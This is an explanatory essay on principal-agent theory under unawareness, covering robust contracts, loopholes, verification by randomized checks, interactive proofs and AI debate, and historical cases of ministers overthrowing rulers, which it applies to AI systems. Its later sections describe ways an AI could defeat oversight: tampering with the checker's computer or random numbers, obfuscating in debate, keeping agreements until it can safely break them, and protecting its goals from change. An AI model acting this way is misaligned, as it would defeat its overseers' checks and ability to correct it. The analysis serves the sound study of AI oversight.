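Suppose old wiring can raise the cost to 80. A builder with that cost would have to refuse an offer of 60, so he tells her about the wiring. If she then thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 80, her best offer is 80. A builder whose cost is 50 now makes 30 instead of 10, so he too would want to mention the wiring.

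Suppose instead that a new technique can reduce the cost to 30. A builder who uses it makes a profit of 30 at the price of 60. No builder tells the principal about it, because if one did, and she concluded that two builders in three used it, her best offer would fall to 30. Builders who use the technique would then make nothing, and those with higher costs would lose the job.

Francetich and Schipper study contracts that also vary the quantity the contractor supplies, but they reach the same two conclusions. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, the contractors who have those costs tell her about them, but if she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her.

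It is almost obvious that the contractor will not mention low costs, since he would be arguing for a lower price. It is harder to predict what cheaper contractors will do when the buyer has overlooked high costs. With three possible costs, the two cheaper types of contractor both gain by mentioning the highest one, as in the example. With more than three, this can fail, because the buyer may respond by focusing on contractors with the higher costs and no longer offering terms designed for a cheaper one. The cheaper contractor then has to take terms meant for another type, and may do worse than if he had kept quiet.

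Francetich and Schipper ask only what each side could reasonably believe. They do not assume that each side already knows what the other will do, since they argue that people facing a new situation have had no chance to learn this. Their results therefore do not require a buyer who has been through the same surprise many times.

The buyer's losses are small in this model because the option she has overlooked cannot damage what she receives. The homeowner who has never heard of the new technique still gets a kitchen worth 100 for the 60 she agreed to pay. If two in three builders use the technique, knowing about it would raise her average gain from 40 to about 47.

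In *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Herweg and Schmidt (2020) consider a buyer whose design for a complex project may contain flaws. Unlike the earlier principals, she knows that she may have missed something. Some of the companies bidding for the contract can see the flaws, but if she simply awards it to the lowest bidder, they have no reason to point them out in time. As Herweg and Schmidt explained in an earlier version of the paper, each bidder prefers to wait until it has won, when the buyer can no longer turn to anyone else.

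Suppose a flaw would cost 10 to correct on paper and 40 once building has started, and that leaving it alone would cost the buyer 60. A bidder who reports it early gains nothing, because every rival can then bid on the corrected design. If he wins the contract and reports it after building has started, correcting it saves the buyer 60 at a cost of 40. If they split the gain of 20 equally, he charges 50 and makes a profit of 10. Rivals who have also seen the flaw may lower their bids to compete for that profit, so the buyer gets some of the money back. But the delay still wastes 30, because the correction costs 40 instead of 10.

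A buyer who paid 10 for an early report would give the bidder as much as he could have made by waiting, and correcting the design would cost her another 10. Herweg and Schmidt constructed a two-stage auction that leads all bidders to report flaws early and gives the contract to the one with the lowest cost. According to the 2018 version of *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, the buyer needs no prior knowledge of what the flaws might be. Bidders predictably conceal flaws when only price counts, but it is much less obvious that a buyer can remove the incentive to do so without being able to describe a single flaw.

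Francetich and Schipper describe a related design by Pram and Schipper (2025) for cases in which several parties each know something the others have missed. A mediator collects their reports and shares them with everyone. The parties can then revise their reports, and the process repeats until nobody has anything to add.

As in the earlier models, the loss in Herweg and Schmidt's setting is limited, because the bidders did not create the flaw and the buyer can always refuse to pay for the correction and accept the flawed design. Herweg and Schmidt's remedy also relies on people recognising a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. Francetich and Schipper note that the auction uses a neutral arbitrator and works only if the parties can verify each flaw afterwards. Studies of construction contracts have found that buyers and builders often disagree about flaws even after the work has finished.

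## Contracts and checks for a principal who knows she is the weaker party

A principal who suspects she has overlooked something can protect herself without knowing what it is, most simply by refusing an offer that looks too good to be true. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (2013) suggests that a wary party may do this. A principal without that suspicion is easier to manipulate. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), as in Auster and Pavoni's model, the agent gains by choosing which of his abilities to reveal to her.

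If she refuses, she also gives up whatever the agent could have done for her. If she wants to delegate anyway, she can try to arrange his pay so that he benefits only from what also benefits her.

### Paying a share of the output

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows some of the agent's actions and fears there are others. She can't say how likely the others are, so she judges each contract by the least it could earn her on average, whatever other actions the agent has. The agent knows all his actions and picks the one best for him. Limited liability rules out fines.

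Suppose a landowner hires a farmer. She knows one method he can use, which produces a harvest worth 100 on average and costs him 25 in effort. She offers him a share α of the harvest, so the known method would leave him with 100α − 25. If he uses a different method, he must gain at least that much from it. Effort can't cost him less than nothing, so his pay must also be at least 100α − 25. For every 1 that he receives, she keeps (1 − α)/α. Multiplying the two gives the least she can expect:

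(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = (1 − α)(100 − 25/α)

| Farmer's share | Landowner's gain if he uses the known method | Landowner's guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |

If she were certain that he had no other method, she would offer a quarter of the harvest and keep 75. But that share only just covers his effort, so he would switch to any effortless method that produced anything at all. Offering him half gives her the best guarantee, 25. At worst, he finds an effortless method with a harvest worth slightly over 50, which he prefers, and she keeps about 25. In general, Carroll found that the best share is √(cost/output), using the known method's cost and output, and that the guarantee is (√output − √cost)², which here is (10 − 5)².

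A bonus for reaching a target protects her less well. Suppose the known method always produces exactly 100, and she pays the farmer 50 whenever the harvest reaches 60. The known method still leaves him with 25. But he may have an effortless method that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. It earns him slightly more than 25 on average, so he uses it. The average harvest is then about 30, and she keeps only about 5 after paying him.

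Carroll's proof shows how to improve on any contract of this kind. On a graph of pay against harvest, the new contract is a straight line from zero through the point where the bonus starts, a harvest of 60 and pay of 50. The farmer now gets five-sixths of every harvest, which is never less than the bonus would have paid. The known method leaves him with about 58, and she keeps 1 for every 5 he receives, so her guarantee rises from 5 to about 12. Cutting his share to one half raises it further, to 25. All she knows about an unknown method is that he would use it only if it were at least as good for him as the known one. Paying him a fixed share makes the best use of that fact because it ties her income to his.

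She does need to know one worthwhile method. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) notes that if she knew none of the agent's actions, no contract could guarantee her anything. Without the limit on fines, she could charge the farmer 75 in advance and let him keep the whole harvest, which would guarantee her 75 whatever methods he had.

### Extensions of the result

The result is the same even if Carroll's landowner fears only one secret method rather than a vast number, but that method has to be capable of producing almost any pattern of harvests. The result can fail if she fears only slight variations on the method she knows. Offering several contracts and letting the farmer choose doesn't help her, even though his choice might reveal something about his methods.

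A share of the output can also be the best contract when the principal knows the cost and average output of every action but not how widely the output varies, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. However, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that a share's worst-case shortfall, compared with the contract she would choose if she knew everything, grows in proportion to the number of actions.

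A landowner who hires the same farmer every year can learn about his methods. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) shows that whether she should use what she learns to adjust his pay depends on how she revises her view of what he might be able to do. Under one rule for revising it, what she learns doesn't help her, and she does best by offering Carroll's contract every year.

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that she can do better by choosing the farmer's share at random and telling him the result before he starts work. In the example, drawing the share from the right distribution between 0 and about 62% raises her guarantee from 25 to about 38. Randomizing helps because no single set of hidden methods is the worst case for every share she might draw. When his share is 50%, the worst case is the effortless method with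 a harvest of 50, which leaves her with 25. If the draw gives him 30%, the same method leaves her with 35.

This improvement disappears if the farmer's methods can depend on the draw. Kambhampati and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume the methods don't depend on the draw when the uncertainty is about something physical, such as which farmer she happens to hire. That assumption is less safe for an AI system that searches for new actions after receiving its goal.

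In large organisations, the person who signs the contract may delegate the work, and a share of the output may then no longer be the best contract for the principal to offer. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, considered a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker. Paying a share of the output is still best if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but fears that the worker can take actions the supervisor doesn't know about. It can fail to be best if the supervisor knows no more than the principal and also prepares for the worst.

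### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only what the contract counts as output. Suppose one of the farmer's unknown methods poisons a river that the landowner cares about, and the damage doesn't show up in the value of the harvest. If the damage is equivalent to a loss of *H* for her, she can guarantee herself at most 25 − *H*. The contract does nothing to limit *H*, because the farmer's pay is the same whether *H* is 1 or 10,000. The harmful action in the first numerical example also did damage that the contract didn't count, and an AI system's goal can also leave out something valuable.

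Including the damage in the measured output helps less than one might expect, because the landowner still can't fine the farmer. Carroll notes that when output can be negative, the best contract pays the agent a share of everything above the worst possible result. Suppose the worst possible result is a loss of *L*. The known method then produces 100 + *L* more than the worst result, and her guarantee becomes

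(√(100 + *L*) − 5)² − *L* = 125 − 10√(100 + *L*)

If the worst possible loss is 21, she can guarantee herself 15. The guarantee falls to zero when the worst possible loss is about 56, and beyond that she can't be sure of doing better than if she hired no one. If the loss could be 10,000, the best contract would pay the farmer about 500 for an ordinary harvest worth 100, to give him something to lose, and she could still end up 880 worse off on average. She needs some way to prevent the action itself when the possible loss is that large.

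The guarantee also depends on the agent having little to gain from bad actions beyond his pay. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit an agent who might steal all the output. If the farmer could get a private benefit of up to 24 from some unknown method, this would have the same effect as raising the cost of the known method from 25 to 49, and the guarantee would fall to (10 − 7)² = 9. With a possible private benefit of 75, it would fall to zero.

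### Leaving a law vague on purpose

Carroll's principal protects herself through the way she pays. A principal who can rely on a third party to interpret her instructions can also protect herself by saying less. *Loopholes* (Chung and Fortnow, 2016) models an argument that James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, made in 1788 against adding a bill of rights to the American Constitution. Iredell thought listing rights was dangerous because people would conclude that the government could infringe any right left off the list.

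In the model, a legislator writes a law and a judge applies it long after the legislator has died. The legislator knows there may be harmful acts he hasn't thought of. He can write a law that only bans all unfair acts, or he can add a list of the harmful acts he has thought of.

Suppose there are a great many harmless acts and, with equal probability, either one or two harmful ones. The legislator has thought of one harmful act. Half the cases that reach the judge concern a harmless act and half a harmful one. The judge can rule immediately or think the case through, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. She dislikes the effort as much as a 15% chance of making a mistake.

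If the law lists no acts, the judge would be wrong half the time if she ruled without thinking. If she thinks, she is wrong 10% of the time, and she considers the effort as bad as another 15% chance of a mistake. The total is only 25%, so she thinks. If the law lists the harmful act, an unlisted act is harmful only 20% of the time, so she does better to allow every unlisted act without thinking. She is then wrong whenever the case concerns a second harmful act, which happens 12.5% of the time. That is more than 10%, so the legislator does better not to list the harmful act he knows about.

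Chung and Fortnow's main result is that the obvious remedy, adding a sentence to say that the list is not exhaustive, changes nothing. A legislator who had thought of more possibilities could add the same sentence just as easily, so the judge can't infer from it how much this one has missed. He can show that he has overlooked a lot only by writing a short law, because a legislator who could have written a longer one would be worse off doing the same. The Bill of Rights that Congress eventually adopted contains such a sentence, the Ninth Amendment.

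Chung and Fortnow base their claim that judges reason this way on a few examples. In one, from 1892, a New York church had hired a pastor from England, although a federal law banned bringing in foreigners under contract to work. The law exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not pastors. The Supreme Court still ruled for the church. Chung and Fortnow suggest that the Court thought the legislators had probably forgotten about pastors, though they admit that the justices may simply have favoured religion.

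The result also depends partly on the assumption that there are at most two harmful acts. Naming one of them makes everything else look fairly innocent, which it wouldn't do if there were hundreds. The judge must also want roughly what the legislator wants. In the model, they differ only in that the judge doesn't care how hard the legislator works. If the agent itself interpreted a vague instruction, it could choose whichever reading suited it.

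Long contracts can also create loopholes through the way their clauses interact. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) quotes a loan agreement clause that uses several defined terms and refers to several other sections. A clever borrower may find a way to combine these that the drafters never intended. A principal who adds a rule to close one loophole can therefore create another.

### Deciding how hard to look

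Before signing a contract, a principal can also spend time looking for what she has missed. In Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), the buyer and the seller are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware", and each chooses how much effort to put into thinking further. Board and Chung's *Object-based unawareness* (2022) later gave a formal basis for the distinction between unawareness and uncertainty that Tirole relies on.

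Suppose a buyer orders a machine built to a standard design. The design has a 20% chance of being wrong for her, which would make the machine worth 50 less to her. Changing the design before production costs nothing, while changing the finished machine costs 10. If she discovers the problem only after delivery, she and the seller evenly split the gain of 40 from fixing it, so she pays him 10 for the change plus 20 for his half of the gain.

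Finding a flaw early saves only 10 in real costs. The buyer saves at least 25, because she also avoids paying most of the seller's extra profit, so she has a reason to spend more on lawyers and consultants than the search is worth to the two of them together. Tirole concluded that contracts can be too complete, meaning the parties put too much effort into finding the right design. They can also put in too little when fixing the finished machine costs nearly as much as the flaw, because the seller then bears part of a real cost that the buyer could have prevented.

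The seller in the example has no reason to look for flaws in the design, and like Herweg and Schmidt's bidders, he keeps quiet about any he happens to notice. He can't sell the information either, since describing the better design gives it away.

Even so, a buyer who can't look for flaws at all does surprisingly well. She expects to pay 0.2 × 30 = 6 for later changes. But the seller also expects the extra profit from those changes, so the buyer negotiates a discount of 5 on the original price. Her ignorance therefore costs her 1 on average. Tirole remarks that a buyer should ideally be bright without appearing so, because she then gets the discount and also finds the flaws.

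This is the mildest treatment of a weaker principal among these models, and it rests on generous assumptions. Both sides know that the chance of a flaw is 20% and that it can cost at most 50. The discount compensates the principal only because they agree on those figures. She also recognises the flaw as soon as the machine arrives, and can still have it fixed. Renegotiating would not help a developer who learns of an AI system's harmful action after it has caused irreversible damage.

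### Checking work that one could not do

A principal who lacks the computing power to follow the agent's reasoning gains nothing by examining it more closely, but she may still be able to check the answer, as with the length of the delivery route. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a well-known example of such a check in the 1970s.

The task is to multiply two large tables of numbers, called matrices. The usual method takes a billion multiplications for two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. Suppose the agent says the product of *A* and *B* is *C*. The principal writes down a column *r* of 1,000 random zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares that with *C* times *r*. If *C* is correct, the two must match. The test multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, which takes about three million multiplications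 in total.

A small example shows why a wrong answer tends to fail. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the agent reports 13 in place of the 12. The principal could draw any of four columns.

| Random column *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | Agent's *C* times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
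| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error found |

She finds the error whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which happens half the time. The same argument works for matrices of any size and any number of errors. Suppose she has drawn every entry of *r* except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry of *C*. Changing that last entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that row, so at most one of the two values can make the mismatch zero. A wrong answer therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent tests with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Running 20 tests on the large matrices takes 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

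This guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. The agent knows exactly how the test works and may have planned its error carefully, but it has to give its answer before she draws the random columns.

### Proofs by questioning

Freivalds's method needs only one message from the agent. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, let the principal ask a series of questions. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person has two pens that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides the pens behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. He can always tell if the colours differ, but he has to guess if they are the same. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct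 answers convince her that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

A similar method can check a sum with far too many terms to add up. Suppose the principal wants the total of the four values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but the agent says 10.

She first asks the agent to add up the results for the two values of *y* and give the sum as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 1 + 7*x*, which gives 1 at *x* = 0 and 8 at *x* = 1, a total of 9. The agent needs a total of 10, so it has to give a false formula, such as 1 + 8*x*. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the false formula is wrong for all but at most one value of *x*. She then picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The agent is now committed to claiming that the two results with *x* = 5 add up to 41, when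 they really add up to 36.

Next she asks for the formula in *y* when *x* is 5. The correct formula is 10 + 16*y*, but the agent has to lie again to reach 41, so it says 10 + 21*y*. She picks *y* = 3, for which the agent's formula gives 73. She works out *f*(5, 3) herself, gets 58, and knows that the agent lied.

With 40 variables instead of two, the sum has over a trillion terms, but she needs only 40 rounds of questions and one calculation. If she picks her numbers from a range of a million, the probability that she will accept a false total is at most 40 in a million. Fortnow, who later co-wrote *Loopholes*, developed this technique around 1990 with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Adi Shamir then used it to show that interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation might take. For example,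 they can establish whether a delivery route is the shortest, which can't be done by measuring the route. The principal can check the agent's answers without the astronomical amount of computing power the agent may need to produce them.

### Paying for a true answer

An interactive proof protects the principal against an agent that will do anything to mislead her. If the agent only wants to be paid, she can do even less work by using what Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali (2012) called a rational proof.

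Suppose the principal wants to know what fraction of the 479 million possible orders for a round of twelve towns are shorter than 300 kilometres. The agent reports a fraction *q*. The principal picks one order at random, measures it, and sets *x* to 1 if it is shorter than 300 kilometres and to 0 if it isn't. She pays the agent 1,000 × (1 − (*x* − *q*)²). If the true fraction is 2%, an agent that reports 2% earns 980.40 on average, and an agent that reports 10% earns 974. The average is highest when the agent reports the true fraction, even though the principal has measured only one order and cannot tell whether the report is right. Azar and Micali used payments of this kind to get answers to very hard counting problems from a single message.

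But the agent's incentive to be honest can be very weak. Reporting 10% instead of 2% costs it 6.40, so a bribe of 7 could buy the wrong answer. If its report is off by a single order in 479 million, it loses far less than a trillionth of a unit. A rational proof therefore suits an agent that cares only about its pay, including minute differences in it.

### Debates between AI systems

The principal can also set two agents against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue over a question while a human judges. If one writes out a trillion-step calculation and gets it wrong, the other points to the first incorrect step, and the judge checks only that step. If both debaters play as well as possible, a judge with limited computing power can in theory settle the same range of questions as in Shamir's result.

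Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of such a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made of simple yes-or-no steps, the judge has to read roughly as many binary digits as it takes to identify one step, plus the few digits involved in that step. For a trillion steps, the total is a little over 40 digits.

The honest debater may be unable to find the incorrect step, though. A dishonest debater can divide its argument into so many claims that neither side can tell which one is false, even though at least one must be. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version, one debater breaks the question into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first then chooses which estimates to dispute.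 They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It isn't obvious how often real arguments meet that condition.

All these methods begin with a precisely stated question. Freivalds's test checks whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, but not whether multiplying them was the right thing to do. Someone could in principle check a proof that Russell's catalyst would reverse ocean acidification, and the proof would be correct. The principal would learn about the catalyst's effect on oxygen only if she thought to ask, or if a debater had a reason to bring it up and the question was broad enough to make it relevant.

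The methods also assume that the agent can do nothing except send messages. If the principal rejects a wrong matrix, she loses only the time she spent testing it, but it is too late to reject an action that the agent has already taken. A message can also do harm if it persuades her to do something she shouldn't, or if she runs a program it contains. The proofs assume that she carries out each step of the test correctly and keeps her random choices secret until the agent has committed to an answer. An agent that can read her random numbers in advance, or change the computer she uses for checking, can pass every test with a wrong answer.

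## Agents able to overthrow their principals

Carroll's farmer may choose a bad method, but a court would stop him from driving the landowner off her land and keeping the harvest. Kings have often had ministers whom no court could stop, and Hanson and his critics used kings as examples when they argued about whether a cleverer agent is more dangerous.

### The twelve-year-old monarch

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or would suffer if all the available advisers became more capable. He found it even less obvious that the cleverest possible advisers would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspected the opposite.

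The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of monarchs whose protectors turned on them. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. In China, the Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest, although he was 27 by then. Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked only at economics, where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and had left out politics, where such betrayals often go unpunished.

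Commenters pointed out that such a list proves little by itself, because it omits the children who kept their thrones and the adults who lost theirs. One proposed comparing how often advisers depose child and adult rulers. If they depose children no more often, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't seem to add to the danger. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned children mainly because Hanson had, and that his point was that economists seldom list being deposed among the problems of delegation.

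### The record of child rulers

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They focused on three rules of succession: primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits; election, usually by a small elite; and agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's eldest brother inherits.

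| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Average age at accession | Average reign in years | Share deposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 16% |
| Election | 386 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 49% |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 35.3 | 9.1 | 57% |

Monarchs who inherited by primogeniture were the youngest at accession and the least likely to be deposed. Youth need not be the reason, because primogeniture also makes clear who the next king will be, and an heir a generation younger than his father has time to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore estimated the effect of age while controlling for the succession rule, parliaments, religion and foreign threats. Each extra year of age at accession was associated with a risk of deposition about 2% higher, which implies that a monarch crowned at 32 faced roughly one and a half times the risk of one crowned at 12. They suggest that nobles stay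 loyal to a young ruler because he will be there to reward them for many years.

This favours Hanson, though not by much. When Kokkonen and Sundell used a narrower list of depositions, which leaves out murders and most deaths in civil wars, they could no longer distinguish the effect of age from chance. Their estimate also assumes that a year makes the same proportional difference at 5 as at 50, so it may mostly reflect the troubles of older rulers. A king who succeeded at ten and lost his throne at forty counts as a young king. They also treat a regent as the child's servant, so they don't count a child as deposed even if the regent makes every decision. By this standard, Cixi never overthrew Guangxu, because he kept his title until he died.

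Historical accounts of child kings are also less bleak than Armstrong's examples suggest. In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, Emily Joan Ward writes that nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to power before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500. Early in that period, relatives often killed boys who stood in their way. After two young Frankish princes lost their father in 524, for instance, their uncles had them assassinated. By the eleventh century such killings had become less common in many kingdoms, and Ward describes the years from 1050 to 1250 as more stable for child kings.

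One of them was Malcolm IV, who became king of Scots in 1153 at the age of twelve and kept the throne until he died. On his accession, the monk Ælred of Rievaulx remarked that a boy who took counsel could sometimes rule better than an older king who relied on his own power. Adults also swore loyalty to future child kings, as the Scottish king and his son did in 1212 to the four-year-old heir to the English throne. The heir became Henry III four years later, during a civil war. William Marshal governed for him as guardian, and Henry reigned for 56 years.

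The Chinese evidence is less encouraging. In *Minor monarchs*, Xiong (2024) used biographical data on emperors over nearly 2,000 years and found signs that a ruler's age affected how effectively the state was run. But Xiong compared child rulers with adult ones, whereas Hanson compared a child with clever advisers to a child with dull ones. To test Hanson's comparison, a historian would have to measure the regents' ability, which neither Xiong nor Kokkonen and Sundell set out to do.

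Across the three succession rules, about a third of Kokkonen and Sundell's monarchs of all ages lost their thrones to domestic opponents, though some of those opponents were rival claimants rather than agents. The role of agents is clearer for modern dictators. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that most departures from office in authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 broke the constitution, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those. Losing power in this way is a larger loss than the modest ones Hanson found in economic models.

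The danger to rulers also fell sharply over time. The criminologist Manuel Eisner's study of 1,513 monarchs, which the University of Cambridge publicised as *Killing Kings*, found that 1.1 rulers were murdered for every 100 years of rule in the eleventh century, and 0.19 in the eighteenth. A decline in ministers' abilities is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Kokkonen and Sundell found lower risks under primogeniture and in states with parliaments, and both became more common during those centuries. That supports Armstrong's emphasis on institutions. It also partly supports Hanson, because a ruler could have able ministers and still be fairly safe once the institutions were good enough.

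### Who would enforce a contract with an AI system

Most agency models assume those institutions, so their agents can shirk or mislead but can't abandon the agreement and take what the principal owns. Armstrong objected that nobody should rely on that assumption with a powerful AI system.

Carlier and Davidson agreed in part. They thought the assumption of enforceable contracts was implausible if AI systems became too powerful for people and their institutions to punish, perhaps because the systems' abilities grew very fast. They thought it was plausible while AI systems were about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the contracts. They added an argument, which they credited to Garfinkel, that people would promptly notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI systems and would stop using them. If so, we should expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people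 use AI systems.

One commenter found this plausible but debatable, and thought it partly assumed what was in dispute. The weak point is the word "promptly", because people would notice in time only if the systems broke small agreements before they could break large ones. An influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano described would have good reason to keep its agreements until it could safely break them.

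People may also notice the danger and delegate anyway. Carlier and Davidson suggested in a footnote that under strong competition, such as a war, a principal might knowingly delegate to a system that could do something catastrophic, because the alternative was to lose. Kings likewise knew that ministers and generals had overthrown other kings, but they kept appointing them because a state larger than the royal household can't run without them.

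Economists have models of contracts that hold without a court to enforce them. Two firms that trade every month may keep their word because each would lose more if the relationship ended than it would gain by cheating once. Carlier and Davidson doubted that this would help with AI systems that the police and the army could not restrain. Instead of trading with people, such a system could copy itself to do the work it needed done, force people to do it, or work with other AI systems.

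Another commenter objected that the discussion took the word "contract" too literally. People delegate to computers by writing software rather than legal agreements, and they will probably delegate to advanced AI by shaping its motivation. That motivation is then the "contract", which the system will enforce more strictly than any court. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop others from changing that goal.

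Carlier and Davidson accepted that enforceability was not a decisive objection to using agency models. But they preferred to keep motivation and enforcement apart, since an agency model treats motivation as the agent's likes and dislikes, and enforcement as part of the background. The objection shows that enforcement is unnecessary only when developers give a system exactly the motivation they want, which leaves no conflict of interest. If they get the motivation slightly wrong, a system that protects its goals will protect the wrong one, and the developers will need some outside means of stopping it.

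### Why a weak ruler picks a mediocre minister

Political economists have built models in which no court protects the principal. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled a dictator choosing a chief minister, or vizier, whom outside enemies may try to win over. A competent vizier is more useful because he is better informed, but he is also better at telling which plots will succeed.

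Suppose, for example, that a plotter asks the vizier to help overthrow the ruler. Three plots in ten are strong, meaning they succeed if the vizier joins and fail if he doesn't. The rest fail either way. The vizier gains 50 if he joins a plot that succeeds and loses 50 if he joins one that fails.

A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones would lose 20 on average by joining one (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 50 = −20), so he stays loyal. If he can always tell, he joins the strong plots, gaining 50 each time, and reports the weak ones. Three in ten plots then overthrow the ruler.

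Most viziers are somewhere in between. Suppose one of them judges plots correctly 60% of the time. Only 39% of the plots he thinks are strong really are, so he still does better to stay loyal. If he is right 80% of the time, the figure rises to 63%. He then joins the plots that look strong, and 24% of all plots overthrow the ruler. He starts joining such plots once his accuracy passes 70%, and below that he is always loyal.

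A ruler with more dangerous enemies has to settle for a worse vizier:

| Share of plots that are strong | Most accurate vizier who stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 10% | right 90% of the time |
| 30% | right 70% of the time |
| 40% | right 60% of the time |

If a court could enforce his promises, the ruler could escape this problem by promising the vizier 50 for every strong plot he turned down. Even a perfectly informed vizier would then have nothing to gain from treason. A dictator can't make that promise convincingly, because he has no reason to pay once the danger has passed. Threats, however cruel, also fail to deter a vizier who is sure that the plot will succeed, because only a ruler who survives can punish a traitor.

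In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin later called the model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for exact forecasts.

Other models derive the same trade-off between loyalty and competence differently. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), a subordinate chooses how loyal to be based on his prospects under the next ruler, and his loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. The next ruler will probably want a competent finance minister too, so a competent minister has less to fear from a change of regime than an incompetent one who owes his post to the present ruler.

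Choosing loyalty over competence has its own drawbacks. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes a dictator safer from day to day but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes decisions that better-informed subordinates have no chance to prevent. Egorov and Sonin's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivization.

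### An agent who wants the throne himself

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier helps somebody else seize power. *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model that the political scientist Scott Gehlbach was developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the agent can take power himself. The ruler can choose to have no right-hand man, and an agent who wins power becomes the next principal and faces the same problem of whom to trust.

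Suppose the throne is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and a failed coup leaves the agent with nothing. If an agent would win a coup half the time, the ruler has to give him 50 to keep him loyal. The ruler has three candidates: a dull one who would add 10 to what he gets from his realm, a middling one who would add 30 and a brilliant one who would add 50. The table shows the ruler's net gain from hiring each candidate, with the candidate's chance of winning a coup in brackets.

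| Ruler | Dull agent | Middling agent | Brilliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inept | −10 (20%) | −20 (50%) | −40 (90%) |
| Average | 5 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 10 (40%) |
| Able | 8 (2%) | 25 (5%) | 35 (15%) |

An inept ruler does best to hire nobody. Gehlbach names this pattern after Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, who had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. An average ruler hires a middling agent, as Stalin did when he relied on Vyacheslav Molotov rather than someone as brilliant as Trotsky. An able ruler can risk hiring a brilliant agent. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who governed Turkey with the help of İsmet İnönü, his eventual successor, for most of his fifteen years in power.

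These results qualify the trade-off, because whether a competent agent is a threat depends on how the agent's ability compares with the ruler's. That makes things worse for Hanson's twelve-year-old, who, like the inept ruler, does worst with the cleverest adviser and would be better off with none. A real child monarch can't go without an adviser, because somebody has to govern until the child grows up.

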